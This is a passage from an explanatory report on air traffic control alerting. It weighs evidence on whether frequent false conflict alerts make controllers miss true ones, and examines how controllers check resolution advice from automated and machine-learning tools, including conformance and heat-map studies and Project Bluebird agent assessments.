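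The average time per diagnosis can mislead in the same way. Twelve alerts would also average 15 seconds if the controller dismissed seven in 5 seconds each and spent 29 seconds on each of the other five. With a 40-second look-ahead, each of those five diagnoses would take up most of the warning time.

### Grading, silencing and holding back alerts

Designers can make each diagnosis shorter or reduce the number of alerts that need one. Grading alerts by urgency does the first. Ruskin and colleagues sorted air traffic signals into four priority levels, after analysing 370 relevant reports from a confidential incident database covering 2015 to 2020 and interviewing former controllers:

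- Priority 1 is immediate danger that requires urgent action, such as an imminent near-collision.
- Priority 2 is a risk of harm that will require action soon, such as a predicted conflict.
- Priority 3 is information that may require action, such as the alert for an unidentified aircraft near one under control.
- Priority 4 covers equipment faults, such as a radar outage.

Today's conflict alert covers both of the first two levels, so the controller has to tell them apart. Incident reports and interviews can show which situations controllers regard as urgent, but not whether a graded alert would help them respond faster. Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from a three-level alert over a two-level one in experiments with student pilots, although those pilots were flying an aircraft rather than sorting several pairs of aircraft at once.

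Grading also carries a risk, because the program calculates the grade from the same tracks and projections as the alert. The duplicate tracks in West African airspace would have received the highest grade because there was almost no distance between them. A real conflict might start with a low grade and become urgent after the controller has put it off.

Distinct sounds could help a controller to identify an alert before looking at the screen. Ruskin and colleagues give the tones that the American terminal system used when they wrote:

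| Alert | What it indicates | Sound |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alert | Two tracked aircraft too close or converging | 1,600 Hz, about eight pulses a second |
| Mode C intruder | An untracked aircraft near a tracked one | 1,600 Hz, about four pulses a second |
| Minimum safe altitude warning | An aircraft too low, or about to be | A warble between 1,600 and 2,000 Hz |
| Special transponder code | Hijack, radio failure or emergency | 1,400 Hz, in pulses of just over half a second |

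The sounds for a predicted conflict and an intruder alert differ only in pulse speed, though Ruskin and colleagues place the conflict one priority level higher. They describe the altitude warning's warble as very easy to recognise. Controllers also tend to respond faster to the altitude warning than to a conflict alert, but they regard it as more urgent, so the sound may not be the reason.

An alert could also name the danger aloud. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that voice alerts for the highest priorities have shortened response times in fields outside aviation. But controllers spend much of the day listening to speech, and a spoken warning could mask a pilot's reply. Controllers also have to learn any additional sounds and tell them apart under pressure. In a study of medical alarms that Ruskin and colleagues cite, people were worse at identifying and locating alarms when they had to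 do a second task while a recording of intensive-care noise played.

Suppressing alerts for hazards that controllers have already handled reduces how often they must work out again why an alert fired. According to Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, American systems give controllers no way to indicate that they have seen a hazard and acted on it. If the systems did, the program could silence that alert and continue to monitor the pair of aircraft. The evidence for this is indirect. Controllers who act have mostly done so before the alert appears, so many alerts could be silenced.

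The program has to restore a suppressed alert if the situation gets worse, and the designer has to decide how much worse. Suppose the controller marks the conflict between A and B as handled, and the program restores the alert if B descends below 5,800 feet. If B's pilot has misheard the clearance, B reaches that altitude 20 seconds after the original alert, leaving only 17.5 seconds before the aircraft pass. A limit of 5,900 feet would give 4 seconds more, but tracking errors and delays would then bring back more alerts for aircraft that had levelled off correctly. Marking the conflict also takes a keyboard entry or a click, and a controller in a hurry could mark the wrong pair.

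Holding back alerts when workload is high would address the bunching directly, but it is the hardest remedy to justify. The optimal alert criterion depends on the harm from false alerts and from misses. False alerts do more harm when the controller is busy, which favors a higher criterion. But misses do too, because a busy controller is less likely to notice the conflict unaided, and that favors a lower one. The theory doesn't determine which effect is larger. Holding back alerts would also require a reliable measure of workload, and eye and brain recordings have so far worked best under controlled conditions. A safer version would delay only equipment messages and other low-priority information during busy periods, and would still give warnings of imminent collision immediately.

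### The FAA's design method and the accident investigators' demands

The *Signal Design Handbook* offers the FAA a method for making these choices. The anesthesiologists who wrote it depend in their own work on alarms that compete with other tasks for attention. They describe a signal by 15 properties, grouped under how, what, where, when and why. These include the signal's priority, how disruptive it is, who receives it, how much information it carries and whether the user can suppress it. Designers interview controllers about each property, score the answers and turn them into specifications.

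Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin tested the method in two studies. In the first, controllers used it to evaluate the existing conflict alert. In the second, a small team from the controllers' union used it to specify a new alarm for sudden dangerous winds, and the team's choices matched those of a large sample of controllers at a national meeting. This match is good evidence that a small team can represent what controllers want. Finding out whether alerts designed this way save time or prevent errors would require a simulation that compares old and new versions in heavy traffic.

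Accident investigators have pressed for better alerts for twenty years. The US accident investigation board (NTSB, 2006) asked the FAA to change both the conflict alert and the minimum safe altitude warning. Its letter cited one midair collision and ten accidents in which aircraft had apparently flown into the ground while under control.

After the Washington collision, the NTSB (2026) issued two further recommendations on conflict alerts. It asked the FAA to make the alerts more noticeable and meaningful according to the severity of the conflict (A-26-20), and to train controllers on the improved system once it is in place (A-26-21). The NTSB left the FAA to decide how to calculate severity and how many levels to use, and did not ask for fewer alerts. If most nuisance alerts were graded as low severity, controllers could dismiss them more quickly, but if many were graded as severe, controllers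 would have much the same work as before.

The FAA's first replies to the board's recommendations became public on 18 May 2026. The Air Current reported that the agency said it had fully addressed seven of them, planned to fully address more than half by the end of 2027 and would give an update on all of them by 31 May 2027. In many of the replies, the agency said only that it was reviewing or evaluating a recommendation. The Air Current's account does not mention the two recommendations on conflict alerts. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board called 11 of the 33 replies unacceptable in September.

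The U.S. Congress may add some pressure through Section 116 of the ALERT Act, a pending bill, which concerns a task force to improve the controllers' conflict alert system. The House passed the bill 396 to 10 in April 2026, according to CBS News' *House passes aviation safety bill in response to deadly midair collision*. Funk (2026) reported in *Congress agrees on civilian plane locator mandate* that the Senate had passed a different bill and that by mid-November negotiators had agreed on requirements for civilian aircraft but not for military ones. The task force will exist only if the final compromise keeps it and both chambers approve the result.

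## Whether frequent false alerts make controllers miss true ones

A controller has to diagnose a false alert, and may also treat the next alert differently because of it. According to the cry-wolf hypothesis, controllers who see many false alerts respond late to true ones or don't respond at all. In *ATC Signaling Systems*, a literature review for the FAA, Ruskin, Corvin and Rice (2020) take the term from Breznitz (1984) and use it for operators who disable or ignore an alarm they consider too unreliable.

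The most direct field test, in American en route centers, did not find that frequent false alerts made controllers miss true ones. But experiments have found that imperfect automation harms controllers' performance, and accident investigators worry that constant alerts desensitize controllers. The alerts in the field studies follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning.

### What would count as evidence

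Unanswered alerts are by themselves weak evidence that controllers miss true ones, because the right response to a false alert is often to do nothing. Suppose, using invented response rates, that controllers at two centers act on 90 percent of true alerts and 10 percent of false ones. At the first center 28 of every 100 alerts are false, and at the second 58. Controllers will then leave about 32 of every 100 alerts unanswered at the first center and about 56 at the second. The totals differ only because a larger share of the second center's alerts are false, since both groups act on the same share of true ones.

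A proper test has to separate true alerts from false ones and compare only the responses to the true ones. It should also exclude true alerts for conflicts the controller had already resolved, because those need no further response. The remaining alerts gave the controller new information. If frequent false alerts make controllers miss true ones, controllers who get more false alerts will respond to fewer of these, or respond more slowly. It would count against the hypothesis if controllers at centers with many false alerts responded as often and as quickly as those at centers with few.

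The 2020 review uses Meyer's distinction between compliance, which means acting when an alert appears, and reliance, which means taking no action as long as the alert stays silent. False alerts should mainly weaken compliance, and a cry-wolf effect occurs when that loss extends to true alerts. Missed conflicts should mainly weaken reliance, because the controller learns that silence does not guarantee safety and goes back to checking the traffic.

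### Unanswered alerts in the FAA's 2007 study

In June 2006, three FAA vice presidents requested a study of safety alerts after a midair collision and a near miss with an antenna earlier that year. In both cases, the controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to the alert. Allendoerfer and colleagues collected about a week of computer records from 5 en route and 17 terminal facilities. The records contained 36,705 conflict alerts, although the en route centers supplied records from only their two busiest hours each day.

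The team then requested voice recordings, mainly for the sectors and hours with the most alerts. Analysts listened to what controllers said about the aircraft in the five minutes before and after each alert. They counted an instruction, a warning to a pilot about nearby traffic or a call to another controller as a response if it dealt with the conflict. They were able to analyze 607 conflict alerts this way. Two of the 17 terminal facilities contributed none of these because their recordings were missing or unusable.

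| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts examined | 231 | 376 |
| At least one response | 87 (38%) | 209 (56%) |
| No response | 144 (62%) | 167 (44%) |
| Estimated nuisance rate | 87% | 81% |

None of the 311 unanswered alerts led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a loss of separation for which a controller was responsible. Many involved flights that needed no instruction. About half of the aircraft in the en route alerts, and 43 percent of those in the terminal alerts, had a special status, such as military aircraft in reserved airspace or helicopters on paths agreed in advance. But Allendoerfer and colleagues also list the possibility that a controller did not see or hear the alert. Voice recordings can't be used to distinguish an alert that a controller examined and left alone from one the controller never noticed.

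The nuisance rates in the last row of the table include both unanswered alerts and those that controllers had answered in advance. Of the aircraft that received a response, 67 percent received it before the alert. Adding 67 percent of the answered alerts to the unanswered ones gives about 87 percent en route and between 81 and 82 percent in terminal facilities. These figures are approximate because the 67 percent describes aircraft rather than alerts and pools both kinds of facility. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, a later paper by the same three researchers (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), excluded the alerts answered in advance and gave nuisance rates of 62 percent en route and 44 percent in terminal facilities.

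When controllers responded only after the alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic warning and 88 seconds for an instruction to the pilot. A cry-wolf effect could produce delays this long, but so could a sensible decision to wait and see. Today's terminal alert looks only 40 seconds ahead. If the older versions looked about as far, many of these responses came after the predicted time of the conflict, so the danger can't have been pressing. In three cases the first response was an instruction that clearly addressed the conflict, and the median delay in those cases was about 4 seconds. Three cases are too few to show that controllers respond promptly to real danger, but they suggest the long delays reflect low urgency more than distrust.

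Allendoerfer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that nuisance alerts desensitize controllers. They based this on research in other fields and acknowledged that their own data did not show how the alerts affected performance. One study they cite found that anesthetists responded to only 3.4 percent of operating room alarms. That rate alone does not show whether the anesthetists ignored important alarms or whether nearly all the alarms were unimportant.

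They also cite a 2005 finding by Wickens and Dixon that people who depend on automation less than 70 percent reliable would do better without it. They argue that conflict alerts fall far short of that standard because more than 80 percent are nuisances. The comparison is doubtful because reliability in such experiments usually means the share of all cases, with or without an alert, that the automation classifies correctly. By that measure, the hypothetical detector that classified 99 percent of aircraft pairs correctly would be well above the 70 percent threshold, even though nine in ten of its alerts were false.

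The lack of operational errors is only partly reassuring. The team checked the error database for all 1,573 conflict alerts in the selected sectors and hours, including those without usable recordings, and found no errors. The true rate could still be as high as about one in 520, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there would have been about 70 errors among all 36,705 alerts. The real number was probably much lower, but a sample of this size can't rule out rare failures, and those are the cases in which a cry-wolf effect would do harm.

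### True alerts in the radar data

Christopher Wickens and his colleagues came closer to a proper test by checking which alerts were true. They published more than one version of the analysis. The journal article *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports 495 alerts, 45 percent of them false. The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) reports 497 alerts, 47 percent of them false.

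The researchers used radar tracks from five centers to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long after the alert it did so, and whether the aircraft lost separation. The share of false alerts ranged from 28 to 58 percent across the centers. Controllers at centers with a higher share of false alerts did not respond more slowly to true ones or leave more of them unanswered, and losses of separation were no more frequent there. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared.

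This is the best field evidence against a cry-wolf effect, because it compares responses to true alerts instead of to all alerts. But the comparison covers only five centers, and differences in their traffic, airspace or staffing could hide an effect. For example, if controllers at the center with the most false alerts were also the most experienced, their experience might have made up for any distrust of the alerts.

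The number of informative alerts is also small. About 270 of the 495 alerts were true. If controllers had already acted in two-thirds of those cases, as the FAA recordings suggest, about 90 remain, or 18 per center. If controllers at one center overlooked one such alert in twenty, the chance that they would overlook none of the 18 would still be 40 percent. The study could probably have detected controllers ignoring a third of true alerts, but not a small increase in the share they overlooked.

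Also, none of the five centers had a false alert rate low enough to serve as a baseline; the lowest was 28 percent. If controllers become wary at 20 percent and hardly more so above that, all five centers would show nearly the same effect, and comparing them would not reveal it.

### Why the two false alert rates differ

The 45 percent that Wickens and colleagues found includes only false alerts. The FAA's 87 percent for en route centers is a nuisance rate, which also includes true alerts about conflicts that controllers were already handling.

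The two rates could be consistent. If both applied to the same 100 alerts, 55 would be true by the first rate and only 13 would be useful to the controller by the second, so at least 42 would be true but useless.

The studies also measured responses differently. The FAA's analysts counted anything a controller said about the conflict, while Wickens and colleagues looked for a change in an aircraft's path. In the FAA recordings, more than 90 percent of the aircraft that received any response got a traffic warning, but only about a third got an instruction. A warning doesn't show up on a radar track unless the pilot then changes course. A controller who had warned both pilots would therefore count as having responded in the FAA study, but might not in the study by Wickens and colleagues.

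The two studies may also share data. Both cover five American en route facilities, and Allendoerfer and colleagues thank Wickens as a collaborator who commented on their analyses. The samples can't be identical, since the FAA team selected 299 en route alerts and analysed responses to 231 of them. But the other study's 495 alerts could easily have come from the FAA team's full records, which held 14,968 en route alerts. Both studies found that controllers often act before the alert, but these findings may not be fully independent, because the two teams may have measured the same events in different ways.

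Both describe equipment that has mostly been replaced. The en route alerts came from the Host computer system, which the FAA had replaced with ERAM by 2015. Most of the terminal facilities used ARTS, which STARS has since replaced, and the rest already had STARS. The 2020 review describes a conflict alert with two stages, one for a loss of separation predicted within 120 to 180 seconds and one for a loss already under way. Predicting that far ahead probably causes more false alerts, but separating the stages may help controllers decide which alerts need immediate attention. The false alert rates and response times from the Host era therefore cannot be assumed to apply to the current systems.

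### Experiments in which imperfect automation did harm

Laboratory experiments are less reassuring. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, Rovira and Parasuraman (2007) gave controllers an automated aid for detecting conflicts in simulated traffic, where some aircraft chose their own paths and were no longer the controllers' responsibility. Controllers detected conflicts better and sooner with a reliable aid than without one, but their performance fell significantly when the aid made errors.

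In a 2010 journal article, Rovira and Parasuraman compared an aid prone to false alerts with one prone to misses. According to the 2020 review by Ruskin and colleagues, they found that both kinds of error seriously harmed controllers' performance. Performance tended to be worse with the misses, although the difference was only marginally significant.

This partly fits the cry-wolf hypothesis. In the 2007 experiment, controllers felt more confident about working without the aid when it was imperfect than when it was reliable, which gave them a reason to disregard it. But the hypothesis doesn't explain the harm from misses, because a controller who distrusts an aid that misses conflicts should search the traffic more closely and find them. If controllers still performed worse, they may have kept leaving some of the searching to the aid, which is too much reliance rather than too little compliance.

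Comparing controllers' performance with an error-prone aid and with a reliable one shows how much errors reduce performance, but not whether the error-prone aid is still better than none. Existing conflict alerts have always produced some false alerts, so the useful comparisons for an air traffic control provider are with no alert and with an alert that makes fewer or different errors.

More false alerts also don't always lead to worse results. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, student pilots performed better with an alert set to give more false alarms and fewer misses than with a neutral one. Catching more conflicts helped them more than the extra false alarms hurt them.

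The high frequency of conflicts and errors in experiments could also distort the results in either direction. A participant who gets several false alerts in one session may learn to distrust the aid faster than a working controller would. But a participant who knows that the session will contain conflicts is likely to watch for them, and may catch one that a controller late in a quiet shift would miss. Participants may also ignore alerts that they would check at work, because no one gets hurt when a simulated alert goes unanswered.

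### What controllers report and do

Controllers' own accounts might include failures too rare to appear in a week of recordings. *Alarms, alerts, and warnings in air traffic control* (Ruskin, Corvin and colleagues, 2021) sorted the 370 confidential incident reports from 2015 to 2020 into hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The reports mention conflict alerts 195 times and the minimum safe altitude warning 139 times.

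These counts cannot give a rate of missed alerts, because controllers file such reports voluntarily and report only a tiny fraction of the alerts they receive. They filed 370 reports in six years, while 22 facilities recorded 36,705 conflict alerts in about a week. Controllers also don't report alerts in proportion to how often they occur. Terminal radar controllers mentioned the altitude warning 70 times and the conflict alert 51 times, but conflict alerts were nearly three times as common as altitude warnings in the FAA's terminal data from 2007. If the proportion was similar in later years, an altitude warning was almost four times as likely as a conflict alert to appear in a report. Controllers probably report what seems dangerous to them, and other evidence suggests that they regard the altitude warning as more urgent.

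The cases most relevant to the cry-wolf hypothesis are among the least likely to be reported. A controller who never noticed a true alert can't report missing it unless someone points it out later, and one who dismissed it may be reluctant to say so. But controllers who are tired of false alerts have a good reason to file a report. The reports can show how an alert fails in practice, but they provide little evidence of how often controllers miss true alerts or whether false ones are to blame.

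Seven West African controllers told Diack and colleagues that they simply suppress conflict alerts, nearly all of which were false there. This is a more direct sign of lost compliance and an extreme case of what the hypothesis predicts, but the survey did not test how these controllers would treat a true alert. Diack and colleagues add that the distrust could spread to other warnings, such as those for low altitude, if they share a sound with conflict alerts. A controller who silences the sound by habit might then silence a warning from a system that rarely errs.

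People can also weaken an alert before it reaches the controller. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe an accident investigation which found that someone at an FAA facility had muffled the altitude warning speaker with paper and masking tape. Even a controller willing to answer every alert might not hear one through a muffled speaker. Measuring response times in facilities with working equipment would not reveal this kind of cry-wolf effect.

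Rules can keep controllers responding to alerts they don't believe. In one recorded exchange from the same study, a pilot asked why a normal approach kept setting off low-altitude alerts. The controller explained that the computer's map of safe altitudes was set wrongly, but that controllers had to pass on the alerts anyway. The response rate at that facility would be high even though the controller expected the alert to be false. The rule protects pilots when an alert is true, but it might also lead controllers to pass on alerts routinely without checking the altitude.

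### Controllers who look for conflicts first

Field studies and experiments may disagree because working controllers search for conflicts themselves instead of waiting for alerts. A conflict goes unhandled only if the controller overlooks it and then either the program fails to detect it or the controller disregards the alert. A cry-wolf effect therefore matters only for conflicts that the controller has not already seen.

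As an invented example, suppose there are 100,000 conflicts and the program gives no alert for 2 percent of them. The table shows how much the number of conflicts nobody handles changes with how many the controller spots unaided and how many of the remaining true alerts the controller ignores.

| Spotted without the alert | True alerts ignored | Unhandled conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 30 |
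| 99% | 10% | 118 |
| 90% | 1% | 298 |
| 90% | 10% | 1,180 |

In the second row, controllers show a clear cry-wolf effect, ignoring one in ten of the alerts that could help them. But they miss only 1,000 conflicts unaided, so ignoring those alerts adds just 88 unhandled conflicts to the 30 in the first row. When controllers spot only 90 percent of conflicts unaided, ignoring the same share of alerts adds 882. The calculation assumes that controllers and the program miss different conflicts. If both tend to miss conflicts with the same awkward geometry, more will go unhandled than these figures show.

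This would also explain why a field study could find no effect even if one existed. If controllers saw 99 percent of conflicts before the alert, only about 3 of the 270 true alerts in the radar data would have been for conflicts they had not already seen. The earlier estimate of about 90 was higher because it counted cases in which controllers had not yet acted, and in many of these they may have seen the conflict and decided to wait.

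Spotting conflicts before the alert may also protect trust. A controller who already knows about a conflict will recognise the alert as correct, even if it is useless, and so has no reason to distrust it. According to the 2020 review, Wickens and colleagues suggested that false alerts may sometimes improve situation awareness by making the controller check two aircraft that will pass close together. This would apply to an alert about an aircraft that is about to level off, but not to one caused by a duplicate radar track. It may also apply less to a machine-learning detector if controllers can't see why it flagged a pair.

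The protection weakens if controllers depend on a tool to find conflicts. *Changing approaches to ATM warning and alert systems*, a list of hazards from the Dutch aerospace research center NLR, includes two for a future tool that checks whether aircraft follow their clearances. The controller may ignore a true alert after too many false ones, or may rely on the tool and fail to notice a deviation that it misses. Measures against the first hazard can make the second worse. In the table, fewer false alerts reduce the share of true alerts that controllers ignore from 10 to 1 percent. If controllers then search less and spot 90 percent of conflicts instead of 99, unhandled conflicts rise from 118 to 298.

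De Rooij (2025), in a dissertation at Delft University of Technology, describes air traffic control as moving toward higher levels of automation, partly in response to staff shortages and growing traffic. It is plausible that controllers will search less for conflicts themselves as automation increases. Controllers who search less may also lose some of their skill at it, which would make them slower to judge an alert.

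Air traffic control providers could watch for this by recording how often controllers act before an alert. If they did so less often after a new tool was introduced, they might be starting to wait for alerts, and false alerts that had done little harm would become more dangerous. The look-ahead time would have to be the same before and after, because an alert issued a minute earlier will more often precede the controller's own detection of the conflict, even if controllers search as carefully as before.

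## Checking solutions proposed by machine learning

Some newer tools go beyond warning of a conflict and propose a solution, such as a new heading, level or speed for one of the aircraft. The controller then has to compare the proposal with a plan of their own or accept it unchecked.

Controllers have so far checked solutions proposed by machine learning mostly in simulators. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, write that the tools in service identify conflicts and predict flight paths without suggesting what to do. The closest exception they know of is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that relies on heuristics. Several tools that researchers have tested with controllers also search through possible maneuvers or follow rules instead of learning from data.

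### What a controller has to check

Suppose aircraft D and E are both level at 35,000 feet and will pass 2 miles apart in eight minutes. The tool proposes turning D 15 degrees left. The controller had planned to climb E, whose pilot has asked for a higher level. To compare the two solutions, the controller must check D's new path for other traffic and work out how long D can stay on it. At 480 knots, D moves about 2 miles left each minute. If the sector boundary is 10 miles to the left, D will come within 2.5 miles of it after about three and a half minutes, and the controller will have to turn it back before then or call the neighbouring sector. Even if the turn is safe, it may create more work than the climb.

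A proposal saves time only if checking it is much quicker than planning. Without the tool, the controller plans a solution to every conflict. With it, the controller checks every proposal and still has to plan after rejecting one. The difference is

time saved per conflict = (share of proposals accepted × planning time) − checking time.

If planning takes 30 seconds and checking a proposal takes 15, the tool saves no time when the controller accepts half its proposals, and saves 6 seconds per conflict on average when the controller accepts 70 percent. This assumes that the controller waits for the proposal before planning. A controller who already has a plan spends an extra 15 seconds checking the proposal, whether or not it is acceptable. A controller who accepts every proposal unchecked saves the full 30 seconds but will not catch a bad one.

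Experienced controllers seem to form their own plan before considering the machine's. In interviews reported by Hurter, Degas and colleagues in *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, experts consistently compared the machine's solution with their own and assumed their own was better. Students gave the two solutions equal standing and more often began to doubt their own when the two differed. One controller was reluctant to accept any solution but his own because he might be unable to recover quickly if a different one went wrong.

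Claims of large workload reductions are doubtful. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025) cites an estimate that automation and decision support could reduce controllers' workload by more than 40 percent, but warns that a tool may add work if controllers reject most of its proposals.

### How the tools find a solution and what reasons they can give

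Search algorithms generate many candidate maneuvers and keep the best. In the genetic algorithm that Hurter and colleagues used, each candidate is a set of flight paths, some changed. The program scores each candidate by how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many turns the controller must order. It then combines and alters candidates, mostly the best ones, and repeats the process.

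Such a program can show which alternatives it tried and how it scored them, but the controller may disagree with the scoring. The algorithm tended to move few aircraft, while experienced controllers sometimes move several so that no single flight bears the whole penalty. A display of conflict-free paths would not show that difference. In *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026) report that optimisation often produces paths that look erratic to controllers and are hard to express in standard radio phrases.

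Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error in simulated traffic. Developers reward it for resolving conflicts and penalise it when aircraft get too close. In a basic version called Q-learning, the program learns a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in traffic situation s. After each trial, it moves that value toward

r + γ × max Q(s′, a′).

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the situation that follows, and the maximum is taken over the next possible actions a′. The number γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The program can therefore show a higher value for a left turn than for a climb, but each value combines safety, distance and whatever else the developers rewarded, so it gives the controller nothing specific to check. More advanced versions use neural networks, whose workings are harder to inspect. Kent and colleagues note that these programs also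 tend to issue many tiny heading or speed changes, which a controller could not sensibly read out over the radio.

Imitation trains a program on conflicts that a controller has solved, to predict what that controller would do. The survey describes an experiment by van Rooijen and colleagues with 12 novices, in which models trained on one person predicted that person's decisions better than a general model did. Guleria and colleagues split the prediction into steps, such as which aircraft to move, when to move it and by what angle. They recorded more than 570 conflict scenarios with two controllers to train two personal models. These models could propose only heading changes, but other studies in the survey found that many controllers prefer to change an aircraft's level.

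The obvious justification for advice from a tool that imitates a controller's recorded decisions is that the controller has solved similar conflicts this way before. This makes the advice familiar, but it still needs a separate check that it is safe in the present traffic, because the recordings can include the controller's mistakes and may contain few rare situations.

### Advice that matches the controller's own style

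Strategic conformance is how closely a tool's solution matches the one the controller would have chosen. In early experiments by Hilburn, Westin and their colleagues, some of the advice matched solutions the same controller had used before. According to the survey, controllers accepted this advice more often and responded to it faster, and the preference was stronger in complex traffic. They may have responded faster because familiar advice takes less effort to check, or because they checked it less.

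In a later experiment, Westin and colleagues gave controllers advice based either on their own style or on another controller's, without telling them about the difference. Controllers accepted 77.8 percent of the advice based on their own style and 66.7 percent of the rest. With the invented times above, the higher rate would save about 3 more seconds per conflict. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study would need about 250 independent decisions of each kind to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that large, so a smaller experiment could easily miss a real effect. The experiment also tested transparency, which is how much a tool shows about what it is doing, why, and how sure it is. A richer display helped controllers understand their options but did not significantly change how often they accepted the advice.

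MAHALO, a European research project, examined conformance and transparency together, using a hybrid machine-learning system it had trained to detect and resolve conflicts. The survey reports that personalized advice appeared to increase acceptance and that transparency could nudge controllers toward more efficient solutions. Combining the two sometimes backfired. When a controller's habitual solution is inefficient, a detailed display can make that obvious and lead the controller to reject advice that would otherwise have seemed natural.

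In *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems*, published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, the project's coordinator says controllers were more open to a system that matched their preferred solutions and did not add to their workload. They were less willing to accept every proposal or to act on one without inspecting it. If controllers keep inspecting proposals before acting on them, the checking time in the formula will never fall to zero.

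Westin and colleagues also compared individual, group-based and optimal advice in a study of 34 controllers. Neither individual nor group-based advice had a consistent effect across the scenarios, perhaps because the samples were small or because controllers did not always solve similar conflicts in the same way. Controllers whose preferred distance between aircraft differed more from the distance in the optimal solution accepted that solution less often, and they adjusted it more when the display was more transparent. A controller who prefers to leave 8 miles may object to a proposal that leaves 6, even if the tool explains it clearly.

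Experience may also affect how much conformance matters. Guleria and colleagues compared two controllers. The more consistent one accepted the other's solutions only when they looked identical to his or her own preferred ones. The less consistent one, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the colleague's solution because it seemed more efficient. In a separate study, the same group looked for a compromise by scoring candidate solutions for both conformance and efficiency. Controllers liked the most familiar advice best, the compromise almost as much, and the most efficient advice least.

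Controllers least need the advice that is most familiar to them, since they would probably have thought of it anyway. Such advice can save some calculation, but it is unlikely to correct a bad habit. If a controller tends to overlook slow overtaking conflicts, a program trained on that controller's decisions may propose maneuvers that create them. The controller might then overlook the conflict and approve the maneuver.

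### The heat-map experiment

Hurter and colleagues tested whether showing the alternatives helped controllers judge a solution. At a French civil aviation school in Toulouse, 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students near the end of their training saw solutions from the genetic algorithm. A plain display, which the researchers called the black box, showed the proposed paths, the order of the instructions and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heat map added the paths the algorithm had explored, in green if they kept the aircraft more than 7 miles apart and in red otherwise. A third display presented the solution as a storyboard.

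The heat map is harder to read than it looks. Where a green area overlaps a red one, an aircraft can pass safely only if the other aircraft also changes course far enough. An uncolored area is not necessarily dangerous, because the algorithm may not have tried many paths there.

For each conflict, participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied one display for 30 to 60 seconds, drew their preferred solution and answered questions. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, compared the heat map with the black box using recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They calculated a workload index by dividing the strength of the theta rhythm at the front of the head, which rises with mental effort, by the strength of the alpha rhythm farther back, which falls with effort. The index was lower with the heat map for both experts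 and students (p = 0.034).

The effect was small compared with the differences between people. The choice of display accounted for about 1.6 percent of all the variation in the index, although the paper's figures imply that it accounted for about a fifth of the variation within individuals. Cartocci and colleagues also report greater willingness to use the tool with the heat map (p = 0.048), no difference in the tool's expected effect on work performance, and an uncertain trend in a brain measure of acceptance. Neither of the two positive results has a p-value below 0.0125, the threshold under a common correction for testing four outcomes. Cartocci and colleagues call the findings exploratory.

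The acceptance results also conflict with the earlier report. Both papers measure acceptance by combining the same two questions, about liking the interface and wanting to use the tool in future. Hurter and colleagues found that participants rated the black box significantly higher than the heat map (p = 0.033). When interviewers asked which they preferred, all 11 experts and six of the ten students chose the black box. Experts said it let them decide faster and did not hide other information on the radar display. Their preference may partly reflect familiarity, but it is hard to conclude from these two papers that the heat map made controllers more eager to use the tool.

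The procedure also gave participants more time and attention for an explanation than controllers usually have. They dealt with one conflict at a time, had none of an en route controller's other work to do, and had at least half a minute to study each conflict. The researchers did not measure how quickly or accurately participants resolved conflicts. The lower workload index could therefore mean that the heat map made checking easier, or that participants saw a large green area and checked less.

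### Agents judged by the standards for trainees

Checking advice takes more effort if the program that produces it does not work to a controller's standards. Project Bluebird, a partnership between the British air traffic provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is testing programs against the standards NATS sets for trainee controllers. Carvell and colleagues based the test on NATS's Basic course, a five-month introduction for all new controllers. They assessed two programs that control simulated traffic. Hawk follows rules drawn largely from interviews with experts. Falcon searches for efficient paths by repeatedly altering its plans and scoring the results. Neither learns from past traffic, but the test works with any program that can give instructions in the simulator.

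Each agent controlled traffic in three half-hour exercises while an instructor watched and wrote a report. A certified assessor then gave overall grades. The test left out speaking on the radio and fixed the agreements with neighbouring sectors in advance, so it covered only part of a controller's job.

| Agent and date of test | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
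| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

Both agents failed on safety, although the assessors' comments record no loss of separation. Trainees have to give instructions that will keep aircraft apart even if they give no further instructions. For example, if an aircraft is climbing toward crossing traffic, the controller can clear it to a level 1,000 feet below that traffic. Clearing it through the other aircraft's level and planning to turn it later would be safe only if the instruction to turn arrived in time. The assessor noted one unsafe instruction by Hawk and six failures to ensure separation by this standard.

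A proposal that includes a later turn would create work for the controller after it was accepted. The tool might correctly predict that the aircraft will stay apart, but the controller would have to remember the turn, and an alert or a call from a pilot could interrupt. Checking the smallest predicted distance between the aircraft would not show that the solution depends on the controller remembering.

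The grades seem reasonably fair to agents. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 recorded exercises, some performed by trainees and some by agents. Their scores correlated moderately, at 0.59 on average, and were about as consistent for agents as for people. Hawk's progress is less certain. Its developers revised it in response to the first assessment, so some of the improvement may come from fixing faults that those particular exercises exposed.

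### Tracing a plan and showing the relevant traffic

Kent and colleagues designed another Bluebird agent, Mallard, so that controllers can trace each instruction to the conflict that prompted it. Mallard uses rules and search, and works only in airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane on each side.

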